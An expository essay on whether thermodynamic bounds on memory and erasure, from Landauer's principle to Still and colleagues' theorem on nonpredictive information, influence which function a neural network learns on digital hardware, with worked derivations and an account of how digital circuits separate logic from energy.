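# Whether thermodynamic limits on memory shape what neural networks learn on digital hardware

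## The argument and the physics it assumes

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy that some operations of a physical memory use. Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, connected this minimum to prediction. They considered systems that a changing environment drives and whose state keeps some record of this driving. They proved that such a system can reach its highest energetic efficiency only if its memory is predictive, meaning that what it retains about the past carries information about what comes next. Their examples are mostly biological and include single molecules, such as the motor protein kinesin, which hauls cargo inside cells. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, used the result in a definition of intelligence that covers both organisms and artificial agents.

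A large language model is also a physical system with memory, and it is trained to predict text. It runs on graphics processors, chips that do many multiplications in parallel and turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. The argument is that the same physics does not explain, or even influence, what the model learns, because the design of a digital computer keeps heat from affecting which function the network learns. Parts of this argument have been published in several literatures, though the whole does not seem to have a single author.

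### Work, heat, entropy, free energy and information

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with a simple model that the physicist Leo Szilard introduced in 1929. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* describes it as a box containing a single gas molecule, with walls that stay at a fixed temperature and a partition that can slide from side to side.

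Work is energy transferred in an orderly way that could also lift a weight. Someone who pushes the partition inward against the molecule's impacts does work. Heat is energy transferred through random molecular collisions. The molecule gains speed from the advancing partition and loses it to the walls, so the work ends up in the walls as heat.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a system's detailed state. If the molecule is equally likely to be in the left or the right half, the uncertainty about its side is one bit, the amount that one yes-or-no answer resolves (in physical units, Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of 2). If the molecule is certainly on the left, that uncertainty is zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings cannot fall on average, so squeezing a molecule that could be in either half into a known half must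 raise the entropy of something else by at least one bit.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work at a fixed temperature. The formula is F = E − TS, where E is the average energy, T the absolute temperature and S the entropy. A molecule known to be in the left half of the box can push the partition outward and lift a weight, but a molecule that could be anywhere in the box cannot, even though its average energy is the same. Their free energies differ by kT ln 2, entirely because of entropy. Thermal energy, kT, is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (a warm room) and is the natural unit of energy at the scale of molecules.

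Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I[s, x] = H[x] − H[x|s], where H[x] is the uncertainty about x and H[x|s] is the uncertainty that remains once s is known. Djordjevic gives an example with two independent coin flips, one relevant to a task and one noise. A register that stores only the relevant flip carries one bit about it, a register that stores only the noise carries none, and a register that stores both holds two bits but still only one about the relevant flip. If the next input repeats the relevant flip and draws the noise afresh, the two-bit register contains one bit of nonpredictive information, which records the present input but doesn't help predict the next one. Still and colleagues showed that keeping this information wastes work.

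### Landauer's principle

The older and better-known limit is on erasure. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, pictured a bit as a particle in a landscape with two dips, one for ZERO and the other for ONE, and asked how much energy it takes to carry out the command "restore to one". Someone who knows where the particle is need not use up any energy. If it is already at ONE, he leaves it there; if it is at ZERO, he pushes it over the hump and gets the energy back as it rolls down the other side. But this takes two different routines, and a computer's circuits apply the same push whatever the data are.

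Landauer showed that without friction, the same fixed push cannot bring the particle to rest at ONE from both dips. He considered the motion in reverse, where a particle at rest at ONE would have to travel to two different places under the same force. The laws of mechanics allow only one path, so the push needs friction, which produces heat.

The Landauer limit, the least heat released when one bit is erased, can be calculated from the one-molecule box. To reset the bit, an operator removes the partition from the middle, reinserts it at the far right and slides it slowly back to the centre, so that the molecule ends up on the left wherever it began. A gas of one molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure kT/V, so halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which goes into the walls as heat. At 300 kelvin this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

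The principle sets a minimum energy consumption only for logically irreversible steps, where the output does not determine the input, though people often read it as applying to every step of a computation. Thirty years later, Landauer wrote in *Information Is Physical* that a computer has no unavoidable energy consumption per step. Flipping a bit (the NOT operation) is reversible, so it has no minimum. The AND operation outputs zero for three of its four possible inputs, so the inputs cannot be recovered from a zero, and the limit applies. Bennett (2011) explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a programmer can in principle avoid irreversible steps by rewriting any deterministic computation as a chain of reversible ones, provided the machine may keep a copy of its input. He adds that the rewritten version need not take much more time or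 memory.

Erasure need not create entropy either. *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited* (2013) shows that infinitely slow erasure of a random bit emits exactly kT ln 2 of heat and only moves the bit's uncertainty into the surroundings. Any heat beyond that reflects entropy production, an increase in the total entropy of the system and its surroundings. But Bennett points out that the intermediate data in ordinary computers are not random, because earlier steps determined them, and erasing such data does create entropy.

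The Landauer limit also doesn't depend on whether the erased record is useful, so Landauer's principle alone implies nothing about prediction. Connecting the limit to prediction requires the further theorem of Still and colleagues.

### How a network learns

None of this vocabulary appears in the training of a neural network. A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. Given some text, the formula produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss, a score for those probabilities, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it is about 0.69. In gradient descent, the computer calculates how the loss would change if each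 weight alone rose slightly, which gives the gradient, then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights are the old weights minus η times the gradient, where η is a small step size that engineers choose. After very many steps the weights settle, and the mapping they define from inputs to outputs is the learned function.

### The five premises

With these concepts in hand, the argument takes five premises. Each is listed with the later section that examines it.

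1. Nonpredictive memory costs energy. "Why useless memory costs work" derives the bound and its conditions.
2. Natural selection acts on organisms partly through the energy they use, so the cost in premise 1 can shape what they become. "Brains and cells also run above the limit" takes this up.
3. Digital computers spend vastly more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. "The bound applied to a chip running a language model" puts numbers on the gap.
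4. The logical behaviour of a digital computer does not depend on the energetic details of its circuits. "How digital circuits separate logic from energy" explains the mechanism, and "Trained networks on analog and spiking chips" looks at hardware where it weakens.
5. The training loss contains no term for heat. "Whether energy use feeds back into training" looks for indirect routes, and "Machines that learn by physical relaxation" covers devices that have no separately computed update at all.

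The conclusion is that the thermodynamic bound is relevant to chip design but does not affect which function a network learns. The section "What the argument establishes and what remains open" returns to this conclusion.

The biological premise is modest, since Still and colleagues suggest that energetic efficiency gives reproducing organisms a competitive advantage but grant that robustness, sensitivity and other criteria also matter. In *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024) call energy use one of the most important fitness costs in evolution, and ask why even biological computers need so much more than Landauer's minimum. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, come within about a factor of ten of that minimum.

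There is little disagreement that artificial machines use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Landauer already expected practical devices to dissipate many orders of magnitude more than his limit. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, say that modern computers use a billion times more, but they give this as a round figure and don't define the operation it refers to. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits at this scale as conceptual benchmarks that current hardware is far from reaching.

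But the separation between heat and learning has to come from the design of the machine and the form of the loss, not from the size of the gap. A cell also runs above the limit, and selection can still favour the cell that wastes less. If a perfect digital chip ran at the Landauer limit and its bits followed the same rules as today's, gradient descent on it would arrive at the same weights. A large gap only makes the theorem's contribution to the electricity bill negligible.

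Premise 4 requires the machine's logical state, the pattern of zeros and ones that its physical condition represents, to screen off the heat from the next set of weights. In philosophy, A screens off B from C when, once A is known, B gives no further information about C. Someone who knows every bit in the machine and the program it is running can work out the next update, and a thermometer reading would not improve the answer. Bennett describes the parts of a computer that encode its logical state as robust by design, so that within limits they evolve deterministically despite small fluctuations around them. Wolpert and colleagues point out that today's deterministic computers use energy to stop thermal fluctuations from disturbing their logical states, so a good part of the heat comes from preventing those disturbances.

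This separation lets a trained network move between machines. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes at length, calls the knowledge in its weights "immortal", because another copy of the hardware can run the same weights after the first one fails.

Premise 5 is true of the standard loss, whose formula contains token probabilities and no energy term. It need not be true of every loss, because researchers can add an energy penalty. Djordjevic cites work by Ali and colleagues in which recurrent networks (networks that feed their own state back as input) developed a predictive organisation when trained under energetic pressure. That result shows what an added energy term can do. The program computes the term as a number, so it would have the same effect on a cooler chip.

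The published work closest to the whole argument is Gamal Eldin's preprint *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (2026). He argues that language models obey Landauer's bound but are "decoupled" from it, because the hardware uses the same energy for a correct derivation as for a confident falsehood. He also notes that a language model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, has the same mathematical form as physical temperature but no connection to the chip's temperature. Both points fit premise 4.

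His experiments support it much less than he suggests. He measured how spread out the models' probabilities over next tokens were, on tasks of increasing difficulty, and found the spread nearly constant while accuracy varied widely. In GPT-4o-mini, for instance, accuracy fell from 95% on grade-school arithmetic to 62% on hard competition problems, while the average spread changed by only 0.019 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But this is a finding about the models' confidence, and he did not measure energy in these experiments. His theorem does not imply that the spread should stay constant either. It shows that the spread depends only on the weights, the temperature setting and the text so far, which includes the question, so a harder question could produce a wider spread. The simpler observation that the chip's physical temperature does not enter the calculation still holds. He also deals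 only with models whose weights are already fixed, so his paper does not cover premise 5, which concerns training.

### Three levels of selection

A thermodynamic selection pressure is a tendency for some variants to outcompete others because they waste less energy. Such pressure plainly exists in computing. The argument is consistent with this, but depends on which variants are competing.

They may be hardware designs. A company that buys thousands of processors will prefer those that do the same arithmetic using less energy, and chip makers design accordingly.

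The alternatives being compared for energy use may be implementations of one function. The weights then stay as they are, and engineers look for a way to run them with less energy, through a better algorithm or a more compact number format. Still and colleagues proposed something like this when they suggested using their result to choose the most efficient hardware for a given predictive algorithm. Wolpert and colleagues report an example from the theory of finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Many automata can apply the same rule, such as accepting only strings with no more than two b's in a row, and under one way of modelling the physics, the smallest automaton for a rule also produces the least entropy. Saving energy can therefore be a reason to choose a smaller automaton for a given rule, but not to choose a different rule.

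Or they may be functions, meaning different mappings from input to output. Gradient descent selects among these according to the loss, and the argument denies a thermodynamic pressure only on this selection. In practice, the line between function and implementation is a little blurry, because a coarser number format usually changes a network's outputs slightly.

In evolution, a mutation that alters a protein changes the material, its energy use and its response to the environment at once, so selection for lower energy use can also be selection for a different response. Neuromorphic chips, which borrow their design from nervous systems, lie between organisms and digital machines. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023) finds their hardware and software harder to separate than those of digital machines, because changing a chip's configuration changes the program it runs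 and, in effect, builds a different physical system.

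## Why useless memory costs work

Premise 1 is a theorem with a short proof. Still and colleagues consider a small physical system in state s, influenced by an outside signal with value x. The system's energy, E(s, x), depends on both. The system sits in a heat bath, surroundings so large that they stay at one temperature T whatever heat flows into them.

One example is Landauer's particle, which sits in a landscape with two dips. A signal, either left or right, makes the dip on that side the deeper one. Heat from the surroundings jiggles the particle, which usually ends up in the deeper dip, so its position records the signal. The record is imperfect because the jiggling sometimes carries the particle over the hump into the shallower dip.

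### Work steps and relaxation steps

Still and colleagues split time into two alternating kinds of step. In a work step, the signal moves from x to its next value x′ while the particle stays where it is. If the particle was in the deep dip and the signal switches sides, the particle is now in a shallow dip, at a higher energy than before. The signal supplied this energy, and it counts as work:

W = E(s, x′) − E(s, x)

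If the signal keeps its value, it does no work. In the relaxation step that follows, the signal stays fixed and the particle moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its old state and the signal's current value. Any energy the particle loses in this step goes into the bath as heat.

After relaxation, the state s contains information about the current signal x. Still and colleagues call this mutual information, I[s, x], the system's memory. The state may also contain information about the signal's next value, x′, and they call this quantity, I[s, x′], the system's predictive power. A system can have predictive power without calculating a forecast. If a signal usually keeps its value, a particle that records the present value also contains information about the next one. Memory minus predictive power is the nonpredictive information, which they nickname "useless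 nostalgia".

### From work to information

Some of the work that the signal does in a work step is recoverable. For example, a particle high in a shallow dip has energy that could, in principle, lift a weight on the way down. The wasted work is the work that the signal did minus the free energy that the system gained.

The formula F = E − TS usually describes systems that have settled into equilibrium with the bath. Still and colleagues use an extended version that works for any distribution of states. It replaces the entropy with the uncertainty about s that remains for someone who knows the signal:

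F = ⟨E(s, x)⟩ − kT H[s|x]

The angle brackets mean an average, and H is in nats. After the signal moves, the free energy becomes ⟨E(s, x′)⟩ − kT H[s|x′]. The particle is still in the same place, but the signal value that one would use to guess its position is different. Subtracting the change in free energy from the average work gives

dissipated work = [⟨E(s, x′)⟩ − ⟨E(s, x)⟩] − [⟨E(s, x′)⟩ − kT H[s|x′] − ⟨E(s, x)⟩ + kT H[s|x]]

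Every energy term cancels, which leaves

dissipated work = kT (H[s|x′] − H[s|x])

Mutual information is symmetric, so I[s, x] also equals H[s] − H[s|x], and likewise for x′. The same result therefore reads

dissipated work = kT (I[s, x] − I[s, x′]) = kT × (memory − predictive power)

This equality is exact for each work step, however far the system is from equilibrium, and it no longer includes the depth of the dips. The energy the signal puts in is still in the particle when the work step ends, so it is not yet wasted. The loss comes from the rise in uncertainty about where the particle is, because the signal's new value is a worse guide to its position than the old value was.

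### A bit that follows a signal

Suppose that after each relaxation step the particle is in the wrong dip 1% of the time, and that at each work step the signal switches sides with probability q. The particle's position then disagrees with the signal's new value in two cases: it was wrong and the signal stayed put, or it was right and the signal switched. The chance of a mismatch is

e = 0.01(1 − q) + 0.99q

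With two equally likely positions, the uncertainty about the particle is the binary entropy h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the chance of a mismatch. The work required per step is therefore kT[h(e) − h(0.01)].

If q = 0.1, then e = 0.108, h(e) is about 0.342 and h(0.01) is about 0.056, so the work required is about 0.29 kT, or 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The particle carries 0.64 nats of information about the present signal and 0.35 nats about the next one.

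The total waste can be calculated separately. For the particle to settle in the wrong dip only 1% of the time, the right dip must be kT ln 99, or about 4.6 kT, deeper than the wrong one. When the signal switches, it raises the particle's energy by 4.6 kT in 99 cases out of 100 and lowers it by the same amount in the remaining one, so each switch does 4.5 kT of work on average. With a switch every ten steps, that is 0.45 kT per step. The particle's average energy doesn't change over a long run, so all of this work turns into heat. The nonpredictive information accounts for 0.29 kT of it. The particle loses the other 0.16 kT when it falls back into the deeper dip without doing any work.

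| Chance that the signal switches (q) | Cost of nonpredictive information | Total dissipation, with full relaxation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 kT | 0.045 kT | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 kT | 0.45 kT | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 kT | 2.25 kT | 28% |
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 kT | 0% |

At q = 0.5 the signal is a fair coin toss, so nothing the particle remembers helps to predict it and all of its memory is nostalgia. In the last row the signal switches at every step, so it is perfectly predictable, and the particle's position carries as much information about the next value as about the present one. Nonpredictive information therefore accounts for none of the waste, yet the system wastes more work than in any other row because the signal leaves the particle in the wrong dip at almost every step. Predictive memory is thus necessary for the highest efficiency but does not guarantee it.

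A system can also dissipate less work by remembering less. If the dips differ so little in depth that the particle is in the wrong one 20% of the time, the dissipated work at q = 0.1 falls from 0.29 kT to about 0.07 kT, but the particle then carries only 0.12 nats about the next value. A particle that ignored the signal would dissipate nothing. Under the theorem, dissipation depends on how much useless memory a system has, not on how well it predicts, so Still and colleagues state their conclusion only for systems that have some memory.

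### The total over many steps, and Landauer's limit again

The split in the example holds in general. Still and colleagues add up all the work and relaxation steps of a run and find that the total dissipated work equals kT times the total nonpredictive information, plus the free energy that the system loses while relaxing. That loss cannot be negative on average, because a system left with a fixed signal moves towards equilibrium. The total dissipated work is therefore at least kT times the total nonpredictive information.

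They then use the bound to sharpen Landauer's principle. Landauer's limit covers the fall in uncertainty about the system's own state, written I_e for the information erased. For a system that is also responding to a signal, the new minimum is

heat released ≥ kT (I_e + total memory − total predictive power)

A run that erases one bit (0.69 nats) and also accumulates 0.29 nats of nonpredictive information must release at least 0.98 kT of heat. Still and colleagues conclude that a computing device that retains memory has to be maximally predictive to approach Landauer's limit. This is the closest their paper comes to contradicting the argument about neural networks. But their conclusion does not imply that a device far above the limit will move towards it, or that anything in the device responds to how far above the limit it is.

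How much of the real waste the bound captures depends on speed. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, studied a two-state system much like the particle above, with an environment that switches at a rate κ and a system that settles at a rate k. When the environment pushes only weakly, the share of dissipation due to nonpredictive information is

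share = 1 / (1 + κ/k)

The share is 91% if the system settles ten times faster than the environment switches, 50% if the speeds are equal, and 9% if the system is ten times slower. For given speeds, stronger pushing raised the share in every case they calculated, so they treat the formula as a lower bound. They checked the bound numerically for two-state systems with unequal switching rates and expect it to hold for larger systems, but they did not prove that.

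Their result affects how much the theorem can explain. When a system closely follows a slow signal, nearly all the waste comes from useless memory, and better prediction is nearly the only way to save energy. But useless memory may be a small part of the waste in a system driven fast by its environment, and a designer trying to save energy there would address other sources first.

### What the proof assumes

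The heat bath sets the temperature in the formula and makes the system's free energy fall as it relaxes. A system with its own energy source, such as a receptor that a cell keeps switched on by consuming fuel, can gain free energy between signal changes, so the bound on the total, as stated, does not follow for it.

Still and colleagues also assume that the system starts in equilibrium. The equality for a single work step holds without this assumption, but they need it to show that the bound also applies to the excess work, which is the work beyond what an infinitely slow change of signal would have taken.

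The more important assumption is that the system does not influence the signal. In Szilard's box, an operator breaks this assumption by looking to see which half the molecule is in and moving the partition accordingly. The next value of the signal then depends on the system's state, so the state can carry more information about the next value than about the present one. In that case the formula gives negative dissipation, as though the operator had gained work for free. This apparent gain disappears only when the operator's own memory is included in the calculation.

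Finally, the only work included in the proof is the work done by the signal, which is the change in E(s, x) when x changes. This definition suits a molecule driven by its surroundings. It is less clear how it applies to a device that receives information through one channel and power through another. The section "The bound applied to a chip running a language model" discusses what would count as the signal inside a processor.

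The proof allows the signal to follow any random process. The system need not encode the signal's statistics, change slowly or stay close to equilibrium. But the proof assumes that the system responds to the signal by a fixed rule. "Memory" here means that the system's current state is correlated with the signal, as the particle's position is. The theorem therefore does not describe a system whose rule improves with experience, as a network's does during training.

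### Where the cost comes from

A second derivation makes the mechanism easier to see. In *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models*, Garner (2021) considered a machine that reads a pattern from a tape one piece at a time, without altering it, and keeps enough in memory to predict the rest as well as possible. He applied Landauer's principle to the change in the combined entropy of the tape and memory, without assuming anything about which drives the other. For a machine that reads one symbol at a time, this gives the same formula that Still and colleagues found.

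He attributed this work to erasing information that the machine had stored about the past but that did not help predict the pattern's future. Keeping a useless record takes no work in itself, but a machine with finite memory must eventually erase it to make room, and erasing it takes work.

Garner also showed that a machine that generates a pattern can avoid this loss by storing more. In his example, the machine has to write a sequence with the same statistics as a shaken coin that flips over with probability p at each step. The simplest machine stores only the last symbol it wrote. It overwrites that symbol when it writes the next one, and for p = 0.1 his formula gives a loss of about 0.33 kT per symbol. A machine that works one symbol ahead, holding each symbol in a buffer before writing it out, loses nothing. When a symbol leaves the buffer, the tape still has a copy, so the machine can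 clear its memory reversibly.

The effect of useless memory also depends on the task. *Thermodynamics of complexity and pattern manipulation* (Garner, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) compared machines that write a pattern with machines that use one up to extract work. Excluding memories that look ahead, like the buffer, the writing machines that stored the least about the past wasted the least energy. The extracting machines produced the same amount of work with any memory that could fully predict the pattern, however much useless detail it also held. So useless memory wastes energy in systems that have to discard it, and the amount wasted depends on how they discard it and what else they are doing.

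### From efficiency to adaptation

The theorem compares systems but does not explain how the better ones arise. Still and colleagues tentatively suggest that they arise because saving energy gives an organism an advantage. For example, the enzyme cytochrome c oxidase pumps protons across a membrane, and a more efficient version can build up a steeper gradient for the cell to use. As evidence that efficiency matters, they cite two molecular motors: F1-ATPase, which rotates, and myosin V, which walks along filaments inside the cell. Both can work against loads close to the largest that their fuel would allow.

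This evidence shows that some molecular machines turn fuel into motion with little waste, but the measurements are of force and torque, so they don't show that the machines do this by discarding useless information. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases about 20 kT, so a loss of 0.29 kT to nonpredictive information would be about 1.5% of that energy. Selection can act on differences that small, but only if other differences between the variants don't outweigh them. Even if efficient systems have to be predictive, the claim that evolution made systems predictive because that is efficient is a hypothesis about biology, and the paper presents it as one.

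They also say that the physics favours systems that hold as much predictive information as their memory allows. This is the goal of a family of learning algorithms that Still had already worked on. They had these algorithms in mind when they suggested using the theorem to choose hardware, so they apply the thermodynamics only after choosing what to compute.

Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation*, tried to find a pressure towards prediction that does not need natural selection. According to a line of physics research called dissipative adaptation, matter driven by an outside energy source tends to end up in arrangements whose formation dissipated a lot of energy. Flames and convection cells persist by using up a store of free energy. If the second law favours structures that dissipate more, it is hard to see why it should ever favour efficient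 ones, and Ueltzhöffer started from this apparent contradiction.

He answers that any such structure must extract enough work from the energy passing through it to maintain itself. Where energy is plentiful, wasteful structures survive as easily as efficient ones. Where the available work only slightly exceeds what maintenance requires, only efficient structures last, and by the theorem of Still and colleagues, an efficient structure with memory must be predictive. He expects this to happen more often as structures draw their energy from other structures. The sun burns hydrogen, life on Earth uses the difference between sunlight and the cold night sky, and each further layer has less energy available to it.

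Ueltzhöffer gives no calculation or simulation of such a hierarchy, though he lists the conditions that a simulation would have to meet. The argument also requires that the energy needed for upkeep not shrink along with the supply, and he says only that it does not necessarily shrink. Still, his condition is useful because it is specific. A system comes under pressure to become efficient, and through that to predict, when it collects its own energy and has little to spare. Persistence alone does not put a system in that position, since the sun has persisted for billions of years without predicting anything.

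### When efficiency requires forgetting

Organisms also change their surroundings, which breaks the assumption that the signal ignores the system. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, worked out what happens then. In their model an agent and an environment pass a physical register (a small system with a few distinguishable states) back and forth. The environment sets the register to a percept, which the agent reads, and the agent then resets it to an action, which the environment reads. All the states have the same energy, so the agent can extract work only by taking in an orderly register and giving back a disorderly one. In units of kT ln 2, the most work it can extract per round is

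H[action | memory] − H[percept | memory]

averaged over many rounds, where both uncertainties are what remains for someone who knows the agent's memory. To do well, the agent's percepts should be predictable to it and its own actions should be as random as possible, even to itself.

If actions have no effect on later percepts, these two aims don't conflict. Fiderer and colleagues proved that in this case an agent extracts the most work if and only if it fully randomises its actions without remembering them and predicts its percepts as well as its memory size allows. This agrees with the result of Still and colleagues.

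If actions do affect percepts, the aims can conflict. One of their examples is an environment with two actions and two percepts, where action 0 always produces percept 0, and action 1 produces either percept with equal chance. To predict the next percept, the agent has to remember which action it took. But an agent that remembers its action has no uncertainty about it, so the first term in the formula is zero and the agent can extract no work. The agent that extracts the most work keeps no memory and chooses action 0 about 71% of the time, which yields 0.27 kT ln 2 per round. A memoryless agent that chooses both actions equally often extracts about 0.19 kT ln 2.

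They used this environment to prove that in some cases, for any memory size, no agent that maximises work is also maximally predictive. The theorem shows that such environments exist but not how common they are.

A second example varies how much the agent's actions influence its percepts. When they have no influence, the predictive agent is the best and extracts a third of kT ln 2 per round. With partial influence, the best agents found numerically discard some information that would have helped them predict. When the actions fully determine the percepts, the predictive agent again does as well as any other.

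So in some environments, even an ideal machine at the physical limit can be thermodynamically efficient without being a good model of its surroundings. Fiderer and colleagues speculate that, in the longer term, designers of AI systems may need to give up some predictive power to save energy if those systems approach thermodynamic limits.

### The maximum-work principle

The strongest published link between thermodynamics and machine learning concerns agents powered by the work they extract from their data. In *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020) proved that, for a certain class of ideal agents, the one that extracts the most work from a sequence of data is also the one whose internal model gives the data the highest probability. Minimising a language model's loss also favours the model that gives the data the highest probability,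 which is the maximum-likelihood principle.

Their result is easiest to follow for one binary symbol, stored in a physical system with two states of equal energy. Before interacting with the symbol, the agent doesn't know which state the system is in, but it has a model that assigns a probability to each. It then acts in two steps.

1. It quickly raises the energy of each state by kT times the negative logarithm of that state's probability. An expected state rises a little and an unexpected one rises a lot. If the symbol that is really there had probability p, this costs the agent −kT ln p of work.
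2. It slowly brings both energies back to where they started while the system exchanges heat with the bath. This returns kT ln 2 of work whatever the symbol was.

The net gain is kT (ln p + ln 2). An agent that gave the actual symbol a probability of 0.99 gains 0.68 kT. At 0.5 it gains nothing, and at 0.01 it loses 3.9 kT. For a sequence of L symbols from an alphabet of size A, Boyd and colleagues derive

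work = kT × (log-likelihood of the sequence + L ln A)

The second term is the same for every model, so the model that maximises the first also maximises the work. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood per symbol. The agent extracts kT (ln A − loss) of work per symbol, so any reduction in loss increases the work.

Memory matters here as it did for Still and colleagues. Suppose the sequence alternates (0101...) but could have started with either symbol. To an agent without memory, the symbols look like coin tosses, so it extracts no work. An agent that remembers the last symbol extracts no work from the first symbol but kT ln 2 from each later one. In general, Boyd and colleagues find that to extract the most work, an agent must remember everything about the past that helps predict the future.

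They end by asking whether the equivalence could mean "that the universe itself naturally learns". A later paper in the same line of work, *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024), is more careful, and acknowledges that maximum work production is "by no means guaranteed" in physical processes in general. It also reports a familiar problem from machine learning, in which a model with too much freedom fits its training data closely and then wastes work on new data. The waste can be unlimited because, if a model gives a symbol zero probability and that symbol turns up, the logarithm in the formula is minus infinity. The paper proposes adding a penalty for complexity during training.

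An ordinary processor training a language model meets none of the conditions for this result. The proof requires the data to be a source of energy. Each symbol must be stored in a physical system that the agent acts on directly, and the agent uses up the order in the data by leaving each system in a random state. A processor can read its training text repeatedly without using it up. Its energy comes from the power supply, and it would get the same amount if the text were gibberish.

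The proof also needs an agent that wastes no energy when the data match its model, so the model has to be built into the way the agent's energy levels change over time. On a processor, the model is a set of stored numbers, and the circuits that multiply them go through the same voltage changes whether the resulting prediction is good or bad. The scheme of Boyd and colleagues also selects among candidate agents by measuring the work each has stored, for instance by how high it has lifted a weight, and keeping the one that has stored the most. Gradient descent instead adjusts a network's weights according to the loss, which the processor computes as a number without extracting any work.

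If each token of text were stored in an ideal system with 50,000 equally likely states, and a model predicted the text with an average loss of 2 nats, a perfect agent could extract about 8.8 kT of work per token, or 3.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. But someone would first have to write the text into those systems, and Garner's analysis of machines that pass a tape around a loop shows that, at a single temperature, writing takes at least as much work as reading returns.

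Even a machine powered by its data would give little support to the idea that physics pulls learning in a direction of its own. The machine would extract more work as its loss fell, so selecting for work would favour the same model as minimising the loss. Boyd and colleagues proved that these two objectives are equivalent, and a network trained on a digital processor reaches the shared optimum, to the extent that it does, by minimising the loss.

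## How digital circuits separate logic from energy

According to premise 4, the logical behaviour of a digital computer does not depend on the energetic details of its circuits. Engineers had to design circuits to achieve this, because the voltages on a chip vary continuously, and heat, neighbouring wires and manufacturing flaws constantly disturb them.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) illustrates the difficulty with a machine that represents the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt. The voltage passes through a chain of blocks, some of which copy it and some of which invert it, turning V into 1 − V. With an even number of inverting blocks, the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out blurred. Every block adds a small error, and the slightly wrong voltage is also a valid voltage for a slightly different picture. Later blocks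 therefore can't separate the error from the signal, and the errors accumulate.

### One bit through an inverter

Digital circuits avoid this by giving up nearly all the information a voltage could carry. Each wire carries only a 0 or a 1, and a wide range of voltages represents each value.

The simplest circuit that works this way is the inverter, which outputs a 1 when its input is 0 and a 0 when its input is 1. In CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current processors, an inverter is a pair of transistors (switches that a voltage opens and closes) stacked between the power supply and ground, with the output wire attached between them. A low input turns on the upper transistor, which connects the output to the supply, and a high input turns on the lower one, which connects the output to ground. The input wire ends at insulated terminals on the transistors, so it operates the switches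 without feeding current into the output.

MIT OpenCourseWare works through an inverter with these limits:

| | Counts as 0 | Counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage a gate may send | 0.5 V or less | 3.5 V or more |
| Voltage a gate must accept | 1 V or less | 3 V or more |

The voltage limits are stricter for outputs than for inputs, and the 0.5 V difference for both 0 and 1 is the noise margin. Suppose a gate sends a 0 at 0.5 V and a neighbouring wire adds 0.4 V of interference. The next inverter receives 0.9 V, which is still within the limit for a 0, so it outputs at least 3.5 V, a clean 1. If interference then subtracts 0.4 V, the following inverter receives at least 3.1 V, which still counts as a 1, and outputs at most 0.5 V. A bit can pass through a million inverters this way, with a 0.4 V disturbance at every step, and arrive intact. In the picture machine, ten errors of 0.4 V in the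 same direction would add up to 4 V.

The guarantee holds only for small enough disturbances. A disturbance of 0.6 V would raise the 0.5 V signal to 1.1 V, in the forbidden zone between 1 V and 3 V, where the inverter may output any voltage.

Restoration also requires amplification. As the input rises by 2 V across the forbidden zone, the output must fall by at least 3 V, so somewhere in that zone a small change in the input must produce a larger change in the output. Outside the zone, the output hardly responds to the input, so errors shrink there. Resistors, capacitors and inductors alone cannot produce this combination of responses.

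The noise margin of a CMOS inverter that switches at half the supply voltage approaches half the supply voltage as the amplification grows, according to formulas in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Microelectronic Devices and Circuits* (2005). With a supply of 0.8 V and a tenfold amplification, the margin is 0.36 V. Heat alone makes the voltage on a wire fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt). For a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁵ farads, a plausible round figure for a short wire on a chip, this is about 2 millivolts, so the margin is about 180 times larger. Thermal fluctuations therefore practically never push a signal at its proper voltage past the margin. Interference between wires and dips in the supply voltage cause much larger disturbances, and designers choose the margin mainly to withstand those.

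### Where the energy for restoration comes from

When an inverter's output rises from 0 to the supply voltage V, the supply moves a charge of CV onto the wire, delivering CV² of energy. Half of this energy is stored on the wire, and the upper transistor turns the other half into heat. When the output falls, the lower transistor drains the wire to ground and the stored half becomes heat too. For the wire above, one rise and fall uses 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

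The formula includes the capacitance and the supply voltage, but not what the bit represents or how degraded the input was. A 0 that arrives at 0.9 V produces the same full-strength output as one that arrives at 0.1 V, although a poor input wastes a little extra energy because both transistors may conduct slightly at once.

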